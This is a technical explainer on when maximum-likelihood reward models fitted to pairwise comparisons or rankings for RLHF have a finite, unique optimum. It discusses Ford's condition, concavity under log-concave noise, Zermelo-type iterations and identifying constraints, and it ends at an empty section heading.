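# Does maximum-likelihood reward model fitting from preference data have a unique optimum?

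## What does it mean to fit a reward model by maximum likelihood?

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, with higher scores for responses that people prefer. Developers of language models fit these functions to preference data, which are records of which of two responses a person preferred or how a person ranked several. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable. The statistical problem is much older than language models. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered his model in 1952.

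Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a developer fits a reward model to their choices, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model until it tends to produce responses with high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a well-known case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. K responses contain K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

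Because people disagree, as that last figure shows, the developer needs a probability model in which the response with the higher score is usually, but not always, preferred. If people never disagreed, the scores would only have to put the responses in the right order.

### Scores, noise and choice probabilities

The standard model of preference data is the random utility model. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, present it in a form that suits RLHF. Each response $i$ has a fixed score $r_i$. Each time a person judges a set of responses, they perceive each score as $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are drawn afresh and independently from a common distribution. The person reports the order of the $U_i$, or only which is highest, but not their values. Fitting means estimating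 the $r_i$ from these reports.

To get a formula out of this, one has to choose the noise. Take the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the chance that $\varepsilon$ falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Response A beats response B when $U_A > U_B$. The probability of that event is an integral over every value $t$ that $U_A$ might take, of the density of $U_A$ at $t$ times the chance that $U_B$ lies below $t$:

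$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_A - t}\exp\!\big(-(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})e^{-t}\big)\,dt = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model. The same noise also gives a formula for a full ranking. Number the responses in the order in which the person ranked them, and the probability of that ranking is

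$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_j}+e^{r_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{r_K}}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model. It describes a person who picks the best response, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks the best of the remainder by the same rule until all are ranked. With two responses, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

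Louis Thurstone, who introduced the noisy-score idea in 1927, used normal noise. If each disturbance has variance $s^2$, the difference of two disturbances is normal with variance $2s^2$, and therefore

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For rankings of three or more responses the Thurstone probability is a multiple integral, and Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, knew of no closed formula for the resulting estimate.

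Each choice of noise has a psychological interpretation. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution is normal in the limit, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, the limit is Gumbel for many kinds of stimuli, which gives Bradley-Terry. Few people choose a reward model for these reasons. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar for pairwise data, and Bradley-Terry has the simpler formula, which helps explain why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical form. The choice can matter more for full rankings. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that normal noise fitted election ballots and people's rankings of sushi better than Plackett-Luce did, unless there was too little data.

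### The log-likelihood and its free constant

Suppose there are $N$ comparisons, and that on prompt $x_n$ a person preferred response $y_n^+$ to response $y_n^-$. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log F\big(r(x_n, y_n^+) - r(x_n, y_n^-)\big),$$

with $F = \sigma$ for Bradley-Terry and $F(z) = \Phi(z/(s\sqrt{2}))$ for Thurstone. For Plackett-Luce data the sum runs over rankings, and each term is the logarithm of the product given above. Machine-learning papers usually put a minus sign in front and minimise. The logistic loss in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is exactly $-\ell$ for Bradley-Terry.

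The independence assumption is questionable when the pairs come from rankings, as InstructGPT's did. Three responses with equal scores have six possible orders, each with probability 1/6. If we split an order into its three pairs and treat them as independent coin tosses, its probability becomes 1/8. The six orders then total only 3/4. The remaining 1/4 goes to the two circular outcomes, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse, and no ranking can produce these. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes the estimate from split rankings as a quasi-likelihood estimate. It can still be a good estimate, but it maximises something other than the probability of the rankings.

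In every version of $\ell$ the scores enter only through differences between responses to the same prompt. Add 5 to the score of every response to a prompt, and no term changes. This shift invariance does no harm in RLHF, because the later training stage ignores the common level too. That stage maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the solution when the language model can take any form:

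$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies every term on the right by the same factor, which cancels because probabilities must sum to 1. Multiplying all the scores by 2 changes the predicted preferences, and also the trained model, because the gaps between scores double while the noise stays the same size.

Statisticians remove the free constant by setting one score to zero or by requiring the scores to sum to zero. InstructGPT's developers added a bias so that the contractors' demonstration answers scored 0 on average. This fixes one constant for the whole model, but a model whose scores for different prompts are unrelated has one free constant per prompt, because people compare responses only within a prompt.

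### Two responses, ten comparisons

The smallest example already contains most of the difficulty. Two responses, A and B, meet ten times, and A wins seven. Under Bradley-Terry only the gap $d = r_A - r_B$ matters:

$$\ell(d) = 7\log\sigma(d) + 3\log(1-\sigma(d)), \qquad \ell'(d) = 7 - 10\,\sigma(d).$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which makes A's expected number of wins under the fitted model equal to its actual number. This happens only at $d = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The log-likelihood there is −6.11, compared with −6.93 at a gap of 0 and −7.27 at a gap of 2. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data best, and so do 100.85 and 100. With Thurstone's model and noise of variance 1, the best gap for the same 70% is 0.74, which is on a different scale.

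If A instead wins all ten comparisons, the log-likelihood becomes $10\log\sigma(d)$, which is −3.13 at a gap of 1, −0.067 at a gap of 5 and −0.00045 at a gap of 10. It keeps increasing towards zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, so no finite gap maximizes the likelihood.

Ten wins out of ten need not mean that A is always better. If A's true chance of winning is 0.9, it wins all ten comparisons about 35% of the time. A pair that people compared only once, with no other data about either response, also has no best finite gap, because one response won every comparison. In the trained language model, with $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4,800. As the gap grows without limit, the probability of B goes to zero.

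### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The plot of $\ell$ against $d$ for the seven-to-three data is a single rounded hill. The curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. If every such line lies strictly below the curve except at its ends, the function is strictly concave and the curve has no straight stretches. A curve that is concave but not strictly concave may have a flat top, where every point is a maximum. A strictly concave curve has at most one maximum, and it may have none. For example, the curve for ten wins out of ten is strictly concave but keeps rising forever as $d$ increases.

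An optimum exists when the likelihood reaches its maximum at finite parameter values. This happens if one response beats another in seven of ten comparisons, but not if it wins all ten.

Uniqueness means that only one set of parameter values reaches the maximum, once we fix the shift that leaves the likelihood unchanged. A maximum can exist without being unique. For example, if we add to the seven-to-three data a response C to the same prompt that nobody compared with anything, the score of C appears in no term of $\ell$, so the same maximum can be reached with any value of that score.

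Gradient methods move until no small step improves the fit. If the likelihood is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, any such point is a global maximum. Without concavity, they can stop at a local maximum that is not global, even when there is only one best weight. Suppose that the gap between A and B depends on a single weight $w$, and that as $w$ increases the gap rises to 0.5, dips to 0.2 and then rises without limit. The seven-to-three data have exactly one best weight, the one at which the gap passes 0.85. But an optimiser that starts from a very low $w$ stops when the gap is 0.5, because a small step in either direction makes the fit worse.

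Identifiability has to do with the model and with which responses people compared, and the outcomes do not come into it. Parameters are identifiable if the choice probabilities, known exactly, would determine them. From the probability $p$ that A beats B one can recover the gap as $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the gap is identifiable whether A happened to win seven times or ten. Fang and colleagues define the term in this way and keep it apart from existence. For free Bradley-Terry scores, they show, a constraint such as a zero sum secures identifiability as long as the comparisons link all the responses together, but a finite maximum also depends on who won. (It requires a chain of wins from every response to every other, a condition on the data called strong connection.)

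Zeng and colleagues write that the reward function that maximises the likelihood is unique once the reward of one reference response is known. This is true if A beats B in seven of ten comparisons, but not if A wins all ten, because the likelihood then keeps rising as A's score increases, even with B's score fixed at zero. Fixing a reference reward removes the freedom to add a constant to every reward, which is an identifiability problem, but it does not guarantee that a maximum exists. Hamilton and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood strictly concave, which is also true only after this constant is fixed, but they assume a pattern of wins and losses that keeps the estimates finite.

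### Three ways to write the reward

The examples so far gave each response its own score. Halpern and colleagues use this arrangement as an idealised case because it isolates how people's disagreements affect the likelihood. A working reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. It can do this with a linear function of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists measured properties of the prompt and response and $\theta$ holds one weight for each, or with a neural network. InstructGPT's developers took a language model, removed its final layer and trained the rest to output a single number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the typical design as a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model.

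The answers to the four questions depend on which of these the developer uses. In all three cases, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave in the score gaps. With free scores or a linear reward, the gaps are linear in the parameters, so the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters too. With a network, the gaps are nonlinear in the weights, as in the example of the single weight $w$, so the log-likelihood may have local maxima that are not global. The choice can also affect whether an optimum exists. With free scores, a response that has won all its comparisons has no finite best score, whereas in a linear model its score depends on weights that other comparisons also constrain. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model itself to the preferences and uses its log-probability ratios as rewards, normally uses a network with the same likelihood.

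## When does giving each response its own score have one best answer?

Suppose that each of $n$ responses to a prompt has a free score of its own. Each prompt is then a separate problem. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times that response $i$ beat response $j$, $m_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ for the number of times that people compared the two, and $p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for the Bradley-Terry probability that $i$ beats $j$. If $W_i$ is the total number of wins of response $i$, the log-likelihood is

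$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log p_{ij} = \sum_i W_i r_i - \sum_{i<j} m_{ij} \log\big(e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}\big).$$

In the example used throughout, people compared three responses, each pair four times. A beat B 3 to 1, B beat C 3 to 1, and A beat C 4 to 0. If the scores must sum to zero, the likelihood has exactly one maximum, at about 1.42 for A, 0 for B and −1.42 for C. This maximum exists even though A won every comparison with C, a result that would leave no finite best gap if A and C were the only responses. Without B's single win over A, there would be no maximum.

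### Observed wins equal expected wins

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so the slope of the log-likelihood in the score of response $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[ w_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) - w_{ji}\,p_{ij} \big] = W_i - \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}\, p_{ij}.$$

The first term on the right is the number of comparisons that $i$ won, and the second is its expected number of wins under the model. At a maximum the two are equal for every response. In the example, A, B and C have 7, 4 and 1 wins. If their scores are $s$, 0 and $-s$, B's equation holds for any $s$, and A's equation becomes $4\sigma(s) + 4\sigma(2s) = 7$, which gives $s \approx 1.42$. With these scores, A's expected wins are 3.22 against B and 3.78 against C, which differ from the actual 3 and 4 but have the same total of 7.

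The log-likelihood depends on the results only through the win totals, as its second form above shows. Suppose A had beaten B 4 to 0, B had beaten C 4 to 0, and C had won one of its four comparisons with A. The totals would still be 7, 4 and 1, so the likelihood function and the best scores would be the same, even though the results would now contain a circle.

### A connected comparison graph allows at most one maximum

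The second derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial r_i \partial r_j} = c_{ij} \;\; (i \neq j), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial r_i^2} = -\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}).$$

This matrix, the Hessian, is minus the weighted Laplacian of a network whose nodes are the responses. Each off-diagonal entry of the Laplacian is minus the weight of the link between two responses, and each diagonal entry is the total weight of one response's links. A link weighs more when people compared the pair more often and when the model gives the two closer to even odds. In the example, at the best scores, the links A–B and B–C each weigh 0.63 and A–C weighs 0.21.

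For any direction of movement $x$, in which the score of response $i$ changes at rate $x_i$, the curvature is

$$x^\top H x = -\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

The second derivative of the log-likelihood as the scores move in direction $x$ is never positive, so the log-likelihood is concave. The derivative is zero only if $x_i = x_j$ for every pair that people compared. In the comparison graph, two responses are linked if anyone compared them. If the graph is connected, these equalities make all the $x_i$ equal, so the movement shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the likelihood unchanged. Once a constraint fixes this shift, the log-likelihood is strictly concave and has at most one maximum. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove this under a stronger assumption about who beat whom, but their argument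 uses only which pairs were compared.

The log-likelihood is concave in the scores $r_i$, but not in the strengths $\gamma_i = e^{r_i}$ that older papers use to write the model. In the seven-to-three example, with B's strength set to 1, the curve bends upwards once A's strength passes about 5.1. Changing variables cannot add or remove a maximum, so there is still just one. But a proof that relies on concavity has to use the scores, and Hunter (2004) changes variables for this reason in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*.

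### Why connection is not enough

Without B's one win over A, A has won all seven of its comparisons, three against B and four against C. The graph is still connected and the log-likelihood is still strictly concave, but its slope in A's score is $7 - 3p_{AB} - 4p_{AC}$, which is positive at every finite score because both probabilities are below 1. If B is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ above C, the best gap for their own 3 to 1 record, the log-likelihood is −2.2785 with A five points above B and −2.2495 with A ten points above B. As A rises further, it approaches −2.2493 without reaching it.

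C never beat A in the original data either, but A's score was finite because C had beaten B once and B had beaten A once. Raising A's score far above B's would have made B's win over A nearly impossible, and raising A's and B's scores together far above C's would have done the same to C's win over B.

### Ford's condition

Lester Ford turned this observation into an exact condition in 1957. As Hunter states it, however the responses are divided into two non-empty groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other at least once. Given a constraint that fixes the shift, the Bradley-Terry likelihood has a finite and unique maximum if and only if this condition holds. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) credits the result to both Zermelo's 1929 paper and Ford's.

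To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that a group $S$ never lost to the responses outside it. Add $t$ to every score in $S$. Results within $S$, and results among the other responses, keep their probabilities. Every win of $S$ over an outsider becomes more probable. If there was at least one such win, the log-likelihood rises from whatever finite scores one started with, so none of them can be a maximum. If nobody compared $S$ with the rest, the log-likelihood does not change at all, and then a maximum may exist but cannot be unique. (Bong and Rinaldo write that the estimate does not exist when the graph is disconnected. In the terms used here the failure may be one of uniqueness alone.)

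For the converse, assume the condition holds and move the scores steadily in any direction that changes at least one gap. Let $S$ be the responses whose scores rise fastest. Some response outside $S$ beat one inside it, and the loser's score eventually exceeds the winner's by an ever-growing amount. The log-probability of that result therefore goes to minus infinity. The other terms can't offset this, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. So the likelihood eventually falls towards zero in every such direction.

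The maximum lies within a bounded region. With all scores equal and $N$ comparisons, $\ell = -N\ln 2$. Any scores that do at least as well must give every observed win a probability of at least $2^{-N}$, so the winner's score can be at most $N \ln 2$ below the loser's. In the example, $N = 12$ and the limit is 8.3 points. C beat B and B beat A, so C can be at most 16.6 points below A. Under the condition, such a chain of wins connects any two responses in both directions, so all the gaps are bounded. A continuous function on a closed and bounded region reaches its maximum, and strict concavity makes the maximum unique.

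Ford's condition can also be stated in terms of chains of wins. If we draw an arrow from each winner to each response it beat, the condition holds exactly when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any response to any other. If no chain led from $i$ to $j$, then $i$ and the responses reachable from it would form a group with no win over the rest. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) states the same condition in terms of Markov chains, requiring that a random walk along the arrows be able to get from any response to any other. The condition is easy to test, because it is enough to choose any one response and check that arrows lead from it to all the others and from all the others back to it.

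Real records often fail the test. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the example of the 2008 National Football League season, in which each of the 32 teams met only 13 opponents and the Detroit Lions won no games, so the estimate did not exist. Yan's remedy is to add a small fraction of a win in both directions to every pair that met, which in effect penalizes extreme scores. Preference data for language models are usually worse, because giving each response its own score works only if some judgments about the same prompt contradict one another, whether they come from different people or the same person. A prompt with a single comparison therefore fails, as does a prompt whose responses only one person ranked, because the top response wins every comparison when the ranking is split into pairs.

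### Which probabilities are finite, certain or arbitrary

When the condition fails, some of the fitted probabilities may still be perfectly ordinary. In the example without B's win, B and C have beaten each other, and the fitted probability that B beats C settles at 0.75 as A's score grows. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to sort every pair in this way before fitting anything. Three outcomes are possible for a pair $i$ and $j$:

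- If chains of wins lead both from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain leads from $i$ to $j$ but none leads back, the fitted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is 1, and that of the reverse is 0.
- If no chain leads either way, the fitted probability is arbitrary: the likelihood is equally high in the limit for every value from 0 to 1.

Some fitted probabilities can be arbitrary even when the comparison graph is connected. Suppose that A beat B once and beat C once, and nobody compared B with C. The graph is connected, but the likelihood approaches its maximum as A's score goes to infinity, whatever the gap between B's and C's scores, so the probability that B beats C is arbitrary.

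The Floyd-Warshall algorithm can find the chains. It starts with a table that marks which response beat which. Then, for each response $k$ in turn, it marks a chain from $i$ to $j$ wherever there are chains from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. The table is complete after one pass through all the $k$. For $n$ responses this takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, a negligible amount of computation for the few responses to a prompt.

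The table also divides the responses into classes in which every member has a chain to every other. Every comparison between two classes had a result with fitted probability 1, so the program can drop those comparisons and fit each class separately, with a finite optimum guaranteed for each. In the altered example, the program drops all seven of A's comparisons and fits B and C from their own four. The fitted gap between B and C changes from 1.42 to 1.10, and the probability that B beats C changes from 0.81 to 0.75, even though the deleted result did not involve C. This happens because the results against A carried information about B and C only while A's score was finite.

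Butler and Whelan's first example shows that checking each team for at least one win and one defeat is not enough to guarantee one best set of scores. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, c and d do the same, and a beats c in the only other game. Every team passes the check, but neither a nor b has lost to c or d, so the fitted probability that either of the first two beats either of the last two is 1. A single game has made the result certain for four pairs of teams, three of which never met. Few people would believe those probabilities, but maximum likelihood gives them.

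These cases match a distinction in logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model. Separation means that some set of scores, not all equal, never puts the loser of an observed comparison above the winner. If some set of scores puts the winner strictly higher every time, the separation is complete and the likelihood can approach 1. If some results force ties, as B's and C's wins over each other do, the separation is quasi-complete and the likelihood has a lower upper limit, here $e^{-2.249} \approx 0.105$. The same idea applies when rewards depend on features, but a table of wins is then not enough to check for separation.

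When some scores are infinite, Butler and Whelan propose ranking teams by their average fitted probability of beating each of the other teams, using 1/2 wherever that probability is arbitrary. In the altered example, this gives A 1, B 0.375 and C 0.125. The average is a sensible summary, but it can't replace a reward because a training algorithm can't use it to determine how large the gaps between scores are.

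### Ford's iteration, with and without an optimum

The condition that observed wins equal expected wins suggests a way to compute the estimate. In terms of strengths it reads $W_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. Divide by the sum that multiplies $\gamma_i$, use the current strengths on the right, and one has an update rule:

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}.$$

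Zermelo published this rule in 1929, and Ford rediscovered it in 1957. In the example, starting from equal strengths gives scores of (0.84, 0.28, −1.11) after one pass and (1.07, 0.21, −1.28) after two, with each set shifted to sum to zero. Near the optimum, each pass multiplies the remaining error by about 0.71, so each further decimal place takes about seven passes.

Hunter explains why no pass can lower the likelihood. Each term $-\ln(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$ in $\ell$ lies on or above its tangent at the current strengths, so replacing these terms with their tangents gives a function that equals $\ell$ at the current point and never exceeds it. This function is simpler to maximize because each strength appears separately, and its maximum is the update above. The update can't lower the simpler function, so it can't lower $\ell$ either. Under Ford's condition the strengths stay within a bounded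 region with only one stationary point, so the iteration converges to the optimum from any positive start.

If there is no optimum, the scores from the same iteration never converge, but they change very slowly. In the altered example, the ratio of A's strength to B's eventually grows by a nearly constant 1.7 per pass, so the gap in scores grows only as the logarithm of the number of passes. It is about 7.4 after a thousand passes and about 14 after a million. The log-likelihood does converge, to −2.249. A program that stops when a pass raises the log-likelihood by less than a millionth would stop after some 1,600 passes and report a gap of about 7.9, which is determined entirely by the stopping rule. For this kind of reason, Hunter insists that convergence should mean convergence of the strengths and not merely of the likelihood. Butler and Whelan remark that when such a procedure reaches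 its limit on iterations, the usual cause is that some estimates do not exist, and they recommend sorting the pairs first.

Faster iterations do not change which data have an optimum, but they can fail in other ways. Newman, in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), proposed the update

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_j/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)},$$

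and found it more than a hundred times faster than Zermelo's in some cases. An undefeated response has a zero in the denominator, so here the program breaks down at once, which is arguably better than a plausible wrong answer. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that the order of updating matters too. If the program updates the strengths one after another and uses each new value immediately, the likelihood never falls and the method converges. If it updates them all at once, it may not converge even when a unique optimum exists. Two responses with a seven-to-three record are enough to see this. Starting from equal strengths, the simultaneous version makes their ratio alternate between 1 and 49/9 for ever, while the sequential version reaches the correct 7/3 in one pass.

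### How often the condition holds

Ford's condition depends on the comparison results, so before collecting the data one can only calculate the probability that it will hold. For three responses, this can be done by counting cases. If the true scores were 1.42, 0 and −1.42, a new set of four comparisons per pair would have a finite optimum only about 47% of the time, so the optimum in the example existed partly by chance. The probability rises to about 80% with eight comparisons per pair and about 99% with twenty. If the three responses were equally good, four comparisons per pair would be enough for about 98%. Large differences in quality make responses easier to rank but make a finite optimum less likely.

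Bong and Rinaldo prove a general guarantee of this kind. Let $\lambda_2$ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian with weights $c_{ij}$, computed at the true scores. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because of the free shift, and $\lambda_2$ measures the curvature of the log-likelihood in its flattest remaining direction. If

$$\lambda_2 \geq 2 \ln n,$$

then Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{n}$. (They divide the matrix by the number of comparisons, which moves that number to the other side of the inequality.) The theorem needs no particular design. It covers any connected comparison graph, and $\lambda_2$ takes account both of badly linked graphs and of lopsided pairs, since either makes it small.

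Suppose people compare each pair of 100 responses once. If all the scores are equal, every link has weight 1/4 and $\lambda_2 = 25$, well above the required 9.2. The requirement still holds as long as the best response beats the worst with probability at most about 0.90. By Bong and Rinaldo's result for this complete design, the odds of the best against the worst can grow as fast as the number of responses, $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. If people compare each pair only with probability $q$, the expected number of opponents per response, about $nq$, replaces $n$.

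The guarantee is weak for small sets. It allows a 20% chance of failure at $n = 100$ and 67% at $n = 9$, and it guarantees nothing at $n = 4$ or below. The condition is only sufficient, so the true chance of failure may be far smaller. The guarantee is better suited to ranking hundreds of players, or language models on a public leaderboard. Fang and colleagues report that developers use the same likelihood for such leaderboards, with the models as the items. For a handful of responses to one prompt, the only way to know whether the scores have one best answer is to check which responses beat which.

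### Which constraint should fix the shift?

Any linear constraint $\alpha^\top r = 0$ removes the freedom to add a constant to all the scores, provided that the entries of $\alpha$ do not sum to zero. If they did, the shifted scores would still satisfy the constraint. Wu and colleagues prove that Ford's theorem holds for every valid choice of $\alpha$. Setting a reference score to zero and setting the sum of the scores to zero give the same score gaps and fitted probabilities, but different standard errors for the individual scores.

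In large samples the variances come from the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian, which replaces the ordinary inverse because the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The example has only twelve comparisons, so its figures are just an illustration. With a zero sum, the estimated variances are 0.57 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.57 for C, a total of 1.49. With B as the reference, B's variance is zero by definition and the total is 2.55. With A or C as the reference, the total is 3.19. In general, using a response as the reference adds $n$ times its zero-sum variance to the total. Wu and colleagues show that the zero sum gives the smallest total of any linear constraint, and they recommend it.

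Their example is a survey from March 2020 in which 52 members of a university department made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The R package BradleyTerry2, which is widely used to fit the model, takes the first item in the file as its reference. In this survey that item was "Virtual Meeting", which appeared in only eight comparisons. All the other activities therefore received wide confidence intervals, which made the survey look uninformative. When the scores were instead constrained to sum to zero, most of the uncertainty moved to "Virtual Meeting", as it should have, given how few comparisons included that activity.

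The choice of constraint does not change the uncertainty in the gaps. In the example, the gap between A and C is 2.84, with an estimated standard error of 1.38, under any of the constraints. Since RLHF uses only the gaps, the choice does not affect the trained model, but it matters to someone reading individual scores and their error bars in a table.

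## Do full rankings and other noise models keep the optimum unique?

At most one set of scores fits full rankings best under the Plackett-Luce model, and the same is true of Thurstone's model if the noise variances are fixed in advance. As with pairwise comparisons, a finite optimum also requires people to disagree in enough places. With other noise distributions, the optimum may not be unique even when the data are ideal, because very heavy tails can give the likelihood several peaks and noise with a limited range can give it a flat top.

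### Why the Plackett-Luce log-likelihood is concave

Number the responses in the order in which a person ranked them. Under Plackett-Luce the ranking adds

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \Big[\, r_j - \log\big(e^{r_j} + e^{r_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}\big) \Big]$$

to the log-likelihood. Each term is a score minus a "log-sum-exp", the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The score is linear and the log-sum-exp is convex, so the difference is concave, and so is a sum of such differences.

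The curvature has a simple form. At stage $j$ the person chooses among the responses not yet placed, and the model gives response $k$ a probability $p_k$ of being chosen. If the score of each response changes at rate $x_k$, the second derivative of that stage's term is

$$-\Big[\sum_k p_k x_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k x_k\Big)^2\Big],$$

which is minus the variance of $x$ under the choice probabilities. It is zero only if all the remaining responses move at the same rate. Since all $K$ responses are present at the first stage, a single ranking is enough to make the log-likelihood strictly concave in the gaps between them. With two responses the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry curvature.

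Hunter proves the general version, in which people may rank different subsets. Once one score is fixed, the log-likelihood is strictly concave if and only if the rankings link all the responses. A finite maximum exists if and only if Ford's condition holds, where "$i$ beat $j$" now means that someone ranked $i$ above $j$.

### When a set of rankings has an optimum

If everyone ranks the same $K$ responses, Ford's condition is easy to check by eye. It fails exactly when, for some $k$ between 1 and $K-1$, every person puts the same $k$ responses in the top $k$ places, because those responses then never lose to the rest. So there is no finite optimum if everyone agrees on the best response, or if everyone agrees on the worst.

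A single ranking never has a finite optimum. If two people rank independently and at random, their rankings have one with probability 1/2 for three responses, 13/24 for four and about 75% for nine. The probability is lower if they can tell good responses from bad. For example, if they rank three responses by Plackett-Luce with scores of 1.42, 0 and −1.42 (the optimum in the earlier three-response example), their rankings have a finite optimum only about 14% of the time.

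Hunter's example is the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 36 races of 43 cars and 87 drivers. Four drivers finished last in every race they entered, so the full data had no optimum. After he removed them, the data for the other 83 had exactly one optimum, and his iteration reached it in 26 passes. Despite strict concavity, an unmodified Newton-Raphson algorithm, which jumps to the peak of a quadratic approximation, behaved badly. Hunter had to replace its step with one of his own whenever it failed to raise the likelihood.

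The scores at the unique optimum were also not very reliable for drivers with few races. P. Jones entered one race, finished fourth and received the top score in Hunter's table, 4.15. M. Martin averaged twelfth place over all 36 races and received 2.08. These scores imply odds of about 8 to 1 that Jones would finish ahead of Martin, but Jones's score is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.57, because it is based on one race.

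### Two opposite rankings

Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The two rankings share no top group, so the Plackett-Luce optimum exists and is unique. A and C get equal scores, and B's score is $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ higher, even though each response is ranked above each of the others once.

This happens because, at the optimum, the number of stages that a response won equals the sum of its fitted probabilities of winning over all the stages at which it was still available. B was available at four stages and won two, since second place out of three counts as a win over last. A and C were each available at three stages and won one. Strengths of 1, $\sqrt2$ and 1 for A, B and C satisfy this condition.

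Normal noise is symmetric, so Thurstone's model with equal variances treats the top and bottom of a ranking alike and gives three equal scores for the same two rankings. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the three pairs from each ranking also gives equal scores. All three methods have a unique optimum here, but the optima are not all the same.

### Log-concave noise gives a concave log-likelihood

For most noise distributions, the probability of a ranking is an integral with no closed form, which makes it hard to check directly whether the log-likelihood is concave. Azari Soufiani and colleagues give a condition that guarantees concavity without computing the integral. Their Theorem 1 states that if each response's noise has a fixed, log-concave density, the log-likelihood of any set of rankings is concave in the scores. The noise can differ between responses. For example, each response could have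 normal noise with its own known variance.

The proof rests on a theorem of András Prékopa: if a function of several variables is log-concave, integrating over some of them leaves a log-concave function of the rest. A person reports the ranking $1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K$ when

$$r_j + \varepsilon_j \ge r_{j+1} + \varepsilon_{j+1} \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, K-1.$$

These inequalities are linear in the scores and the noise together, so the combinations $(r, \varepsilon)$ that satisfy them form a convex set. The function that equals the noise density inside this set and zero outside it is log-concave in $(r, \varepsilon)$, because the density is log-concave and the set is convex. Integrating it over $\varepsilon$ gives the probability of the ranking, which by Prékopa's theorem is log-concave in $r$. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of such probabilities, so it is concave.

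Up to a constant, the log-density is $-x^2/2s^2$ for normal noise and $-x - e^{-x}$ for Gumbel noise. Both are concave, so the theorem covers Thurstone's model with fixed variances and gives a second proof for Plackett-Luce. Log-concave noise has since become a standard assumption in work on human feedback, including that of Alovisetti and colleagues.

### Cauchy noise is a counterexample

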